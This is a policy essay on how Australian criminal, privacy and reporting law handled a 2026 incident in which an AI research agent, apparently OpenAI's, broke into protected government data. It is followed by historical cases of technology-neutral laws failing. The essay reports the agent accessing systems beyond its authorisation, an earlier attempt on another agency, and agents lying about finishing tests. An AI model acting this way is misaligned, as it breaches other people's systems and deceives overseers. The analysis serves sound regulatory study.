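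Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data protected by a computer's access controls. The prosecution must prove that a person intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI had that intention and knowledge. The company wanted figures on medical spending, and its security team recorded the intrusion only eight weeks later. The agent itself cannot be guilty, because the offence applies to persons. As Patrick (2026) points out in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?*, a bot has no legal personality and cannot go to prison.

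Under the Code, a prosecutor can attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, even if no individual manager planned it. But the physical act must normally be that of an employee, officer or agent of the company. "Agent" here means somebody who acts on the company's behalf, and an AI agent is probably not one. A court might accept that OpenAI itself caused the access by running the software. Even then, the prosecution would have to show a culture that tolerated breaking into other people's computers, which is a much more serious accusation than careless supervision. In November the press reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. The most likely reason is the requirement of intent and knowledge.

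This is a narrow coverage gap. If an OpenAI employee had ordered the break-in, the offence would have applied as written.

Privacy law was not much use either. Organisations that hold personal information must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. The agent apparently took no personal information, so this notification scheme rightly did not apply. If the agent had copied patients' records, the duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the records and did not know about the intrusion. OpenAI might have broken other privacy rules by collecting the records, but the scheme would not have required it to notify anyone.

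*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*, a law firm's guidance note, suggests that a person whose data leaks in this way might sue the AI provider for a serious invasion of privacy and use court procedures to obtain more information. Australians have had a statutory right to bring such a claim since June 2025, but they must show that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, so a patient would have faced much the same obstacle as the prosecutor. The note also recommends strong contracts until the law catches up. This is sensible advice for a business that buys an AI agent, but a contract does not protect against a stranger's agent.

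Australia also requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, large hospitals and banks, to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72 hours. These duties apply to whoever runs the system under attack, and they largely exclude the federal government's own computers. A third law requires larger businesses to report any ransom they pay to hackers.

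All of these reporting duties fall on the victim. Legislators had reasonably assumed that an intruder would be a criminal or a foreign spy, who would never report himself. OpenAI was an identifiable company with detailed records of what its agent had done, but no rule required it to tell anyone. The intrusion did not fit the legislators' assumption because no hostile person had planned it, which makes it a technological discontinuity in the sense used earlier. More skilful hacking by criminals or spies would still have fit that assumption.

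| Problem | Law in June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters protected files and nobody intended it to | Criminal Code offence of unauthorised access | Coverage gap: the offence needs a person's intent and knowledge |
| A developer supervises its agent carelessly | No general criminal offence; negligence law helps a victim who can prove loss | Coverage gap in criminal law |
| Personal records leak | Privacy Act notification | Not triggered; the duty would have fallen on the agency that held the records |
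| The developer discovers what its agent did | None | Coverage gap: no duty to tell the victim or the government |
| A person deliberately uses an agent to break in | Criminal Code offence of unauthorised access | Covered, but an enforcement gap if the victim never notices |
| The agency receives a warning | Internal procedures | Not a gap in the law: staff took 12 days to ask the company for details |

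The enforcement problem in the fifth row is easy to overlook because the discussion has focused on intent. The government learned of the intrusion from the company, 83 days later. If an employee had ordered the intrusion and the company had kept quiet, the offence would have applied, but the police would not have known there was anything to investigate.

### The rapid review

PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, asked officials for recommendations on reporting requirements, how agencies share information, what AI firms should have to disclose, and the security of government networks. They also asked whether current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms were "sufficient and effective". This is an unusually direct request for a gap analysis, and it covers enforcement as well as the wording of the law.

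PM&C's partners in the review included Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and the AI Safety Institute. The government released the recommendations on 10 November, less than seven weeks after publishing the terms of reference, and released the full report later. The earlier Australian reviews had each taken many months.

The speed meant some loss of independence, because Services Australia and the Signals Directorate were helping to judge a response they had taken part in. The officials still criticised their own side. Since 2024 Australian law has provided for a Cyber Incident Review Board with statutory independence and the power to require documents. The board would probably have been slower, and its job is to draw lessons from incidents, not to recommend new criminal offences.

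PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in timing and method, and that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so nobody considered its wider implications early. The emails are consistent with this. OpenAI's message concerned a "security vulnerability" and arrived in the inbox for vulnerabilities, so staff treated it as one and checked whether the weakness was real before anyone asked what the agent had been doing there. The report has about seven pages on reporting duties, incentives and offences, and about ten on the government's own incident management and cyber security.

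The first two of the 18 recommendations concern closer cooperation with frontier AI companies, including staff exchanges. Three others relate directly to the gaps in the law, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) gives their wording.

Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour (an AI system doing something its developer or user did not want) as well as hacking by agents. Australia already has a 72-hour reporting rule for critical infrastructure. If the same deadline had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the intrusion. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew, and a deadline that starts when the company finds out cannot shorten that part.

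A reporting duty might even lengthen the delay. The Law Commission's invented company had a reason not to read its AI system's messages, because doing so would give it guilty knowledge. A developer has a similar reason not to search its old records, because the reporting clock never starts if it doesn't search. OpenAI searched its records voluntarily. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, or the clock needs to start when a reasonably careful company would have known about the incident.

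Setting the threshold for reporting is also difficult. A company that looks through billions of runs will find a lot of misaligned behaviour, most of it trivial, such as an agent lying about finishing a test. Officials could not pick out the serious cases if the company reported everything, but a duty to report only proven intrusions would let it keep quiet about failed attempts, such as this agent's attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare an hour or two before. Recommendation 4 partly addresses this by asking the government to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The protections would be modelled on an existing rule that limits what officials may do with information that organisations volunteer about cyber incidents. That rule is mainly meant to reassure victims, so extending it to the company whose software did the damage is a bigger step than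 the recommendation's wording suggests.

### The "failure to prevent" offence

Under Recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department would consider two changes to criminal law, and the government could adopt either or both. The first is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. The second is a separate offence for a company that develops an AI model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

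Australia already has an offence of this type. Since 2024 a company has been liable if an employee, contractor or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The prosecution does not have to show that any director knew. But the offence still depends on a person who intentionally paid the bribe. With an AI agent there may be no such person, and the model itself cannot commit a crime for the company to prevent. Drafters would therefore have to define the harmful conduct by what happens, such as access to protected data without permission, regardless of anyone's state of mind.

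They would also have to decide who must prove whether the company took reasonable steps. Under the bribery offence, the company has to show that its procedures were adequate. Recommendation 8, as worded, makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so the prosecution would normally have to prove it. The evidence would be in the company's own records, and nobody has yet settled what reasonable supervision of an internal agent looks like. This version of the offence could therefore cover the conduct but be hard to enforce. A regulator that set clear standards would help, since a prosecutor could then point to the standard the company had ignored.

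The offence as worded applies only to developers. In June OpenAI both developed and operated the agent, so the question of who else might be responsible did not come up. If a business adapts another company's model and deploys it with too much freedom, the business may be the careless one, and the offence would not cover it.

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The offence in recommendation 8 would instead apply to the company. Either kind of liability could discourage the candour that recommendation 4 is meant to encourage, since a company that reports quickly may be handing over evidence against itself. One solution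 would be to count prompt reporting as one of the reasonable steps.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but accepting Recommendations 3 and 8 commits it only to having officials consider options, which it can then reject.

### Policy before and after the breach

Ministers had begun to move away from the December 2025 plan before they knew about the breach. In July 2026 the government set up an Office of AI inside PM&C. That month it also outlined consumer measures, including the digital duty of care, further privacy reforms and new consumer protections, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government outlines AI consumer safety priorities*. In September, before the breach became public, it published PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper on data centres and AI training.

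Neely (2026) reports in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that the paper proposed national standards for data centres of 30 megawatts or more, and safety conditions, including incident reporting, for companies that train frontier models. Officials had therefore thought of a reporting duty independently of the Medicare breach. But they had attached it to training in Australia, mainly as a condition of building infrastructure there, so it would not cover an agent that a foreign company runs from its own computers overseas. The breach showed that training in Australia was the wrong trigger, because an agent can harm Australians wherever its developer trained it.

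On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a regulator with power to impose significant penalties (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). The government listed six obligations. When a reporter asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly, so the table considers what each obligation might have done about the events of June.

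| Proposed obligation | Probable effect on the June incident |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Could have prevented it, because the duty covers models before release |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Might have prevented it, if the company had counted internal research agents as a risk |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Up to four weeks' earlier warning |
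| Allow independent evaluation of models | Depends on whether evaluators see internal versions without the usual safeguards |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Little: OpenAI already published one |
| Respond to updated standards as technology changes | None in June, but useful for the next kind of incident |

The first obligation is the most important one here, although the public argument has been mainly about notification and punishment. It matters that the duty covers development, because a rule that applied only once a company put a model on the market would not have covered this agent.

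The sixth obligation is relevant to the problem of reopening a review. If Parliament lets the regulator update the standards, Australia won't need a new Act each time capabilities change. Much depends on how the bill is written and whether Parliament can reject a standard.

The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and Neely expects it early in the year. Draft bills on privacy and the digital duty of care are out for comment. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. This applies even if a person checks the program's output.

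### What the earlier exercises had said about agents

Good Ancestors described almost this event ten months before it happened. In its example, an agent doing market research breaks into a database. 80 per cent of its experts rated current measures against such actions inadequate, and its submission also pointed out that the guilty mind would be missing. The charity deserves credit, but more for its scenario and legal argument than for the percentage, which a minister could not have used to decide which section of the Criminal Code to amend.

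IMDA's lawyers in Singapore had considered a similar hypothetical case, in which an AI personal assistant hacks a cloud company to book a class. They concentrated on whether the cloud company could recover its losses. In the Medicare case there was little loss to recover, and the victim mostly wanted to know what had happened. The British exercises also dealt mainly with who would be liable, and much less with who must warn the victim.

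In 2025 reviews, the TGA and Treasury both asked who is responsible for what an AI system does, but neither administered the Criminal Code. Recommendation 8 assigned that question to the Attorney-General's Department. This may be the most useful legal result of the breach, though a minister who compared the two reviews could have done the same in 2025.

Nearly all the earlier exercises also involved a hypothetical product that a company had sold or put to use. The agent in June was still inside the company that built it and had no customers. The TGA looks at the purpose for which a maker supplies a device, consumer law applies only where there is a consumer, and a supervised trial requires a company to apply to join. None of these gives officials a reason to look at an unreleased model. The AI safety institutes can study such models only if developers cooperate, and Australia's institute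 heard about this one nine days after OpenAI's email.

### What an incident can test

A real incident settles arguments that other methods leave open. In 2025 Treasury declined several changes for lack of evidence, and until the breach a sceptic could have said that evidence was also lacking for agents that break into computers. The breach revealed facts that no lawyer could have worked out from a statute, such as how often Services Australia checked its inbox and how long a warning took to reach the Prime Minister's office. It did fairly little harm. Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, but warned that the implications might be more serious in other areas.

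But one incident is weak evidence of how common such events are. PM&C noted that OpenAI and Anthropic later revealed comparable incidents outside Australia, and The Straits Times linked the wider unease about AI to the same cases. Both companies keep detailed records, searched them and published what they found. The known cases therefore come from the developers that are easiest to regulate. The remedies also fit those developers, since five of the six obligations depend on the developer being a large company with security staff, a safety framework and something to lose in Australia.

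The breach also draws more attention to similar harms than to those without a clear date, culprit or political embarrassment, such as a chatbot that slowly worsens somebody's delusions or competing agents that drift into charging the same high price. PM&C partly resisted this by including misaligned behaviour of any kind in recommendation 3 and by warning that AI will change the risk of hazards other than cyber attacks. The privacy and duty-of-care bills have not visibly lost priority either, although both were under way before September. Smaller repairs, such as Treasury's proposal on software updates that introduce a defect and the TGA's question about programs on overseas servers, are more likely to lose priority because they need parliamentary time and no incident has created pressure for them.

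The rules made in response to the breach will also fail to cover some similar breaches. People can run agents on their own computers with open-weight models, which trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by only a few months. Suppose that in 2027 a student overseas gives one of these agents a similar research task, and it gets into the same statistics service. The student is not a frontier AI company, may never read the agent's records, and did not intend the intrusion. Services Australia would have to detect the intrusion itself, which it apparently did not do in June.

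## Neutral laws that failed when the technology changed

Australia's offence of unauthorised access to data does not name any hacking tool, but it is written as if a person were behind every break-in, so it did not fit the AI agent in the Medicare breach. Older laws have failed in a similar way. Court rulings on these laws, and legislatures' attempts to fix several of them, show which wording failed and how long the fixes took.

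A law is neutral in form if its text names no particular technology, and neutral in substance if it still achieves its purpose after the technology changes. Anyone can check neutrality in form by reading the text, but neutrality in substance depends on what the drafters assumed, which often becomes clear only when somebody builds something they did not expect.

In the table, the time to repair runs from the ruling, review or draft that exposed the problem to the new wording.

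| Law | Hidden assumption | What broke it | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK embryo law, 1990 | Every embryo comes from fertilisation | Cloning | 19 days for an emergency ban, 7 years for the definition |
| UK forgery law, 1981 | A forger makes something that lasts | Logging in with a stolen password | 3 years |
| US email law, 1986 | People have abandoned mail they leave for six months | Cheap online storage | Congress passed no new wording |
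| Australian copyright law, 2006 | People record television on their own machines | Recording in a company's data centre | Parliament passed no new wording |
| US copyright law, 1976 | A company that relays television sends one signal to many homes | A separate antenna and copy for each viewer | The Supreme Court extended the old wording |
| EU gene-technology law, 2001 | Breeders cause mutations at random | Gene editing | More than 7 years |
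| Australian gene-technology rules, 2001 | The same | The same | 3 years |
| EU draft AI Act, 2021 | The maker knows what a system is for | General-purpose AI | 32 months, before the Act took effect |

### Embryos without fertilisation

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to create or use a human embryo outside the body. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In 1990 every human embryo began with an egg and a sperm, so it made no difference whether "where fertilisation is complete" described embryos in general or limited the Act to those created by fertilisation.

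In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had replaced an egg's nucleus, which holds almost all its genes, with the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell. This technique, cell nuclear replacement, produces an embryo without fertilisation.

The drafters of the 1990 Act had considered cloning. The committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose 1984 report was the basis of the Act, had discussed it, and the Act barred the HFEA from licensing one method, replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. But the Dolly method replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo, so this ban did not cover it either.

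In 1997 the House of Commons science committee recommended widening the definition to include cloned embryos and any other manipulated cells that could grow into a human being, according to *Topical Issue, week ending 30 November 2001*, a member of parliament's account for her constituents (Jones, 2001). Ministers declined. The health minister Hazel Blears told MPs that government lawyers had advised that a court would look at the purpose of the Act as well as its literal words (Hansard, *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*).

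The ProLife Alliance, which opposes embryo research, then asked the High Court to rule that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed. He thought the government had a powerful case, but he read the words literally and held that an embryo that had never been fertilised could not be one "where fertilisation is complete" (*Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*). The ruling meant that anyone in Britain could clone a human embryo without a licence, whether for research or to make a baby.

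Parliament closed part of the gap in 19 days. According to the Department of Health's notes on the new law, *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), the government introduced a bill on 21 November, the Lords passed it on the 26th, the Commons passed it on the 29th, and it became law on 4 December. Blears said the hurry was necessary because people from overseas had announced they would come to Britain to clone humans. Under the UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), anyone who places in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" faces up to ten years in prison.

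The drafters of the emergency bill avoided repeating the first mistake by naming no cloning technique, so that the ban would also cover methods nobody had yet made work. But during the debate, MPs noticed another assumption in the words "in a woman". They asked about a cloned embryo in an animal, an artificial womb or, one day, a man's body. The bill did not cover those cases, nor did it cover research on cloned embryos or their export. Blears promised to return to such matters if the government lost its appeal.

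The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, the Lords held that the words about fertilisation set when protection begins and did not limit which embryos are protected. This is purposive interpretation, in which a court looks beyond a statute's literal words to what Parliament meant to achieve. Lord Bingham warned that if courts read every provision literally, drafters would feel obliged to provide for every possible contingency.

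It is disputed whether the 1990 Act failed at all. In the Lords' view, it had always covered cloning, and the gap was one judge's mistake, which stood for nine weeks. The Court of Appeal was more open about the effort needed to read the Act that way. It would accept a "strained" reading if the words could support it and Parliament's purpose plainly required it, according to *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, a digest of its judgment.

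Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, distinguishes straining a statute from "recasting" it, which means treating it as though Parliament had chosen different words. His main example is a 1981 case on an abortion law that protected doctors but did not mention nurses, who were by then administering a new drug treatment. The Lords held by a narrow majority that the nurses were acting lawfully. Lord Wilberforce dissented, calling the result "rewriting", but the Lords adopted his test for new inventions in a cloning case 22 years later.

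Even if the Lords were right, the wording had failed in practice. For more than four years after Dolly, a scientist who wanted to know whether cloning a human embryo without a licence was a crime had to rely on a prediction of how judges would rule.

Parliament replaced the definition with a broader one in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. An embryo is now a live human embryo, however it was created, and ministers can extend the definition by regulation as science develops. Parliament also repealed the 2001 Act, because the new rules on what may be placed in a woman made it unnecessary.

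Embryo models have tested the new wording too. Scientists can now assemble these structures, which closely resemble early embryos, from stem cells. Some scientists expect that an examiner will one day be unable to tell the two apart. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (Jackson, 2024) explains that the HFEA works on the assumption that the models are not embryos. Scientists therefore need no licence for them and can grow them past the 14-day legal limit for embryos. Ministers had not used their power to extend the definition of an embryo to include them. If they did, every rule for embryos would apply to the models at once, because the Act does not let the HFEA apply a lighter regime.

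Australia's broader legal definition covers human embryos made by processes other than fertilisation. When researchers reported an embryo model there in 2020, the licensing committee halted the work, decided that the model met the definition, and issued the first licence in October 2022, according to *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, said in June 2026 that this interpretation had effectively halted the research in Australia. It wants Britain to write separate rules for the models. Neither country's definition names a technique, but the British one may now be too narrow and the Australian one too broad.

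### A forgery that lasted a moment

In the winter of 1984 to 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's passwords to get into Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over the telephone network. They read data without permission, altered some of it and ran up charges on other customers' accounts, mostly to show off their skill. Britain had no law against hacking, so prosecutors charged them with forgery, and a jury convicted both in April 1986.

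The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 was worded more neutrally than most laws of its time. It covered any false "instrument", including a disc, tape or other device on which information is recorded or stored "by mechanical, electronic or other means". It also treated deceiving a machine as deceiving a person. A prosecutor who read only these provisions could reasonably have expected them to cover a computer crime.

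It was hard to identify what the hackers had forged. When a customer typed in an identification number and password, the Prestel computer briefly held them in a small area of memory, checked them against its records and then wiped them. Near the end of the trial, the judge asked what the false instrument was supposed to be. The Crown eventually argued that it was this area of memory while it held the stolen details.

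The Court of Appeal rejected this in July 1987. A forged cheque carries a message about itself (this is a cheque) and an instruction for the reader (pay this sum). The judges found no such pair of messages in the computer's memory. They also pointed out that the hackers were accused of forging and deceiving the same part of the computer, which made the charge absurd.

In the final ruling, the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988), Lord Brandon decided the case on the ordinary meaning of "record" and "store" alone. Both mean keeping something for an appreciable time so that somebody can retrieve it later, and the computer had kept the password only long enough to check it.

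The drafters had allowed for every medium a forger might use, but had assumed that he would make a lasting object. The courts did not try to stretch the Act. Lord Lane, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, called the prosecution "Procrustean", meaning that it forced the facts to fit the Act, and said he reached his conclusion "without regret". The defendants had got into a database by a trick, which was not a crime, and he left it to Parliament to decide whether it should be.

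It would therefore be unfair to blame the forgery law, which still protected people who rely on documents, as Parliament intended. The gap was in the criminal law as a whole, which had no offence aimed at the conduct.

Parliament fixed the law through the usual reform process. Five days after the Lords' ruling, a Home Office minister told MPs that the government would wait for the Law Commission, according to Hansard (1988). The Law Commission consulted that September, and an MP introduced her own bill in April 1989. By October, the Law Commission had recommended new offences, according to Hansard (1989). The Computer Misuse Act became law on 29 June 1990. The All Party Parliamentary Internet Group, a group of MPs and peers, later called this extremely rapid for legislation, which is true compared with the other cases here.

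The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* describes the conduct directly instead of comparing it with forgery. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform any function to get into a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. It does not matter where the computer keeps a password or for how long. But like the Australian offence, this one requires somebody with intent and knowledge. It therefore assumes that such a person exists, an assumption that an AI agent broke in June 2026.

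### Old email

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 gave email less protection as it aged. Investigators needed a warrant, which a judge grants only on evidence of probable cause, to read an unopened message that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. A subpoena was enough for opened messages and for any message older than 180 days (Lee and Marsh, 2011, *Sixth Circuit Requires Warrants for Production of All Stored Electronic Communications*). A grand jury subpoena does not require a judge to find probable cause.

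The distinction made some sense at the time. Storage was expensive, and people typically dialled in and downloaded their messages to their own computers, so a message still on the provider's machine after six months looked abandoned. Storage then became so cheap that providers offered to keep everything. In 2004 Google's Gmail gave each user a free gigabyte so that nobody would need to delete a message. As people left years of mail on providers' servers, a rule meant for abandoned messages came to cover much of their correspondence.

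The test case concerned Steven Warshak, a herbal supplement seller whom federal agents suspected of defrauding customers. His internet provider, NuVox, secretly saved copies of his emails for the agents. They obtained the messages without a warrant, using a subpoena in January 2005 and a court order in May. NuVox handed over 27,740 emails in all, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *U.S. v. Warshak* (2010).

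In December 2010 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that people can reasonably expect their email to be private, as they can with letters and telephone calls. The government therefore needed a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. The judges called the Act "unconstitutional" insofar as it let the government take emails without a warrant, as quoted in EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010). No federal appeals court had answered the question before, according to Welty's *Big News about Law Enforcement Access to Email*.

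Warshak gained little from the ruling. ZwillGen's *Sixth Circuit Holds That Email Is Protected by the Fourth Amendment* describes the government's argument that its agents had relied in good faith on an Act of Congress. The court accepted that argument, so the emails remained in evidence and his convictions stood.

The Lords had saved the embryo law by interpretation, but the judges could not do the same for this law because "180 days" can only mean one thing. The limit was easy to apply and named no product or company. But it was based on the cost of storage when the law was written, just as the old American cattle laws had relied on the price of fences.

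The court's ruling bound only the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Large email companies elsewhere began to insist on warrants anyway, and in 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that the distinction no longer had a principled basis. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for a bill to abolish it. The Senate never passed the bill, partly because civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot obtain warrants, feared losing access to evidence. In the meantime, a gap analysis based only on the statute's text would have described a rule that the big providers had stopped accepting.

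### Television recorded on somebody else's machine

In 2006 the Australian Parliament made it legal to record a television broadcast for private and domestic use in order to watch it at a more convenient time. The exception, section 111 of the Copyright Act, protects "a person" who makes such a recording and does not mention video cassettes or hard drives. Viewers had been recording broadcasts on machines at home for decades, so it was clear who made the recording.

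In 2011 the telephone company Optus launched TV Now. A customer chose a programme and pressed "record" on a phone or computer. Optus's data centre then made copies of the broadcast in four formats for that customer, who could watch them for 30 days. On some devices, customers could start watching about two minutes after the live broadcast began. The football leagues had sold Optus's rival Telstra the rights to show matches online and on phones, and the leagues and Telstra went to court against Optus.

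The court had to decide who had made the recording. In February 2012 a Federal Court judge, Steven Rares, held that the customer had made it by pressing the button, much as she would with a video recorder. In April three appeal judges reversed his decision. They held that Optus had made the recording, either alone or together with the customer, because it had designed and run the system that did the copying, and that a company copying for profit was not recording for private and domestic use. They added that technological neutrality could not override the clear and limited purpose of the section, and that courts should not redraft it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

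Viewers could call this a failure, because pressing "record" was lawful when the box was in the living room but exposed the provider to liability when it was in a data centre. The football leagues could reply that Parliament had excused home recording and never intended to permit a commercial service that undercut the live rights. Both descriptions are accurate. In 2013 the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended replacing the exception with a general fair use test, based on purpose and market effect instead of who pressed the button, but the government did not adopt it.

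American courts considered a similar service under a more broadly worded law. Congress had rewritten copyright law in 1976, partly to reverse two Supreme Court decisions that had let cable companies relay broadcasts without paying. The 1976 Act gave copyright owners control over public performance, which includes transmitting a programme to the public "by means of any device or process", whether viewers receive it together or separately.

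Aereo, which launched in New York in 2012, designed its equipment around those words. It installed thousands of antennas about the size of a small coin. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo assigned her her own antenna, made a copy for her alone, and streamed it to her a few seconds behind the broadcast. Aereo argued that it was making thousands of private transmissions rather than a public one, and that the subscriber was the one performing because she chose the programme. Two lower courts accepted enough of this argument to let the service continue.

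The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2014, by six votes to three. Justice Breyer reasoned that Aereo so closely resembled the cable companies Congress had meant to cover that the technical differences did not matter. Justice Scalia dissented. He thought that Aereo did not perform at all, because its machines acted only on subscribers' choices, and that Congress should close any loophole in the law. Aereo then asked for the compulsory licence that lets cable companies relay broadcasts for a set fee. The Copyright Office and a district judge refused, and the company filed for bankruptcy that November.

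The wording covered the new technology in America, but the ruling left some uncertainty. The majority had to say it was not deciding about cloud storage or other services, because engineers can't tell from a rule based on likeness to cable television which likenesses count. In the cloning and email cases, people came across the gap by accident. Aereo had studied the law and designed a technically wasteful system to get around it, so the law had shaped the technology that tested it.

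### Gene editing in Europe and Australia

The European Union's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms covers any non-human organism whose genetic material has been changed in a way that does not happen naturally through mating or recombination. Developers need official assessment and approval before releasing such an organism. The directive exempts organisms made by "mutagenesis", the deliberate causing of mutations. For decades, plant breeders had soaked seeds in chemicals or exposed them to radiation, grown thousands of plants and kept the few with a useful change.

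Gene editing spread quickly after scientists adapted the CRISPR system in 2012. An enzyme cuts the DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often makes a small error, or mutation, when it repairs the cut. This is mutagenesis in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is far quicker and more precise than the methods breeders used when the directive was written, and it had no long history of use.

A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and other groups took the matter to court, and France's highest administrative court referred it to the EU's Court of Justice. An adviser to the Court recommended reading the exemption to include the new methods. In July 2018 the Court rejected that reading. It relied on a recital, an introductory statement of the directive's aims, which says the directive should not apply to techniques with conventional uses and a long safety record. Gene editing had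 neither, so edited crops needed full approval.

The Court's purposive reading made the law stricter than a literal reading would have. Environmental groups thought the law had worked as a precautionary law should, by holding back a new technique until someone had shown it was safe. Many plant scientists thought it had failed, because a small edited change can be identical to a natural one, and plants altered more haphazardly with radiation needed no approval. The ruling also left an enforcement gap, because an inspector with a sample of imported grain may have no way to prove that a plant was edited if it is identical to a natural mutant.

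A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law was not fit for purpose for some of the new techniques. In July 2023 the Commission proposed separate rules that would exempt plants from most of the old requirements if their changes were limited and of a kind that conventional breeding could produce. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, more than seven years after the judgment.

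Australia began with similar wording. Its Gene Technology Act 2000 covers any technique for modifying genes unless regulations exclude it, and the 2001 regulations excluded mutant organisms made without introducing "foreign nucleic acid". Some gene-editing methods insert a short DNA template to guide the repair, and lawyers could argue over whether a template that leaves no foreign sequence behind counted as foreign. The Gene Technology Regulator opened a technical review in October 2016 instead of waiting for a court case. The government amended the regulations in April 2019, and the main changes took effect that October.

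| How the breeder changes the plant | EU after the 2018 ruling | Australia after the 2019 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals or radiation, at random | Exempt | Exempt |
| A cut at a chosen place, with no template | Full approval | Exempt, if nothing foreign remains |
| A cut with a template to guide the repair | Full approval | Regulated |
| A gene from another species | Full approval | Regulated |

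Australia draws the line by method, so its rule is not very neutral in form, and two breeders who produce the same plant may still face different rules if only one of them used a template. But Australia did settle the question in three years. Its Act kept a broad definition and left the exceptions to regulations, which a government can amend without a new statute. The EU's exemption was in the directive itself, so changing it required the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

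### The EU's AI Act before it became law

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a general law on AI that would ban a few practices and place heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of certain products, or if its intended purpose was on a list that included hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. The intended purpose was the use the provider described in the system's instructions and advertising. Australia's TGA uses much the same test for medical software.

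This approach implicitly assumed that every system has a purpose chosen by its maker. It seemed neutral because a biased hiring program is equally harmful whether it uses a neural network or a simple formula. But the assumption was already false when the Commission published its draft. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could draft letters, write code and summarise documents on request, although few people outside the field had used such a model.

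The draft placed few duties on the maker of a model like this, because the model was not intended for any of the listed uses. An employer could have used it to rank job applicants, a high-risk purpose, without being able to correct the model. The British government later used the example of Ms Smith to illustrate this problem.

Member states' negotiators noticed the gap within months and at first made it explicit in the text. Their November 2021 revision stated that makers of general-purpose systems were not covered merely because somebody might use the system for a listed purpose. They changed direction in 2022, and on 6 December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, governments agreed a position that would apply some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament voted for separate duties on the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and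 Italy, concerned for their own AI companies, argued for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act took effect in August 2024.

The final Act keeps the list of high-risk purposes and adds rules for the models themselves. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider markets it. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An employer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a high-risk provider, but the original provider must cooperate.

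Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as test results or the number of users, and can change the threshold without a new Act.

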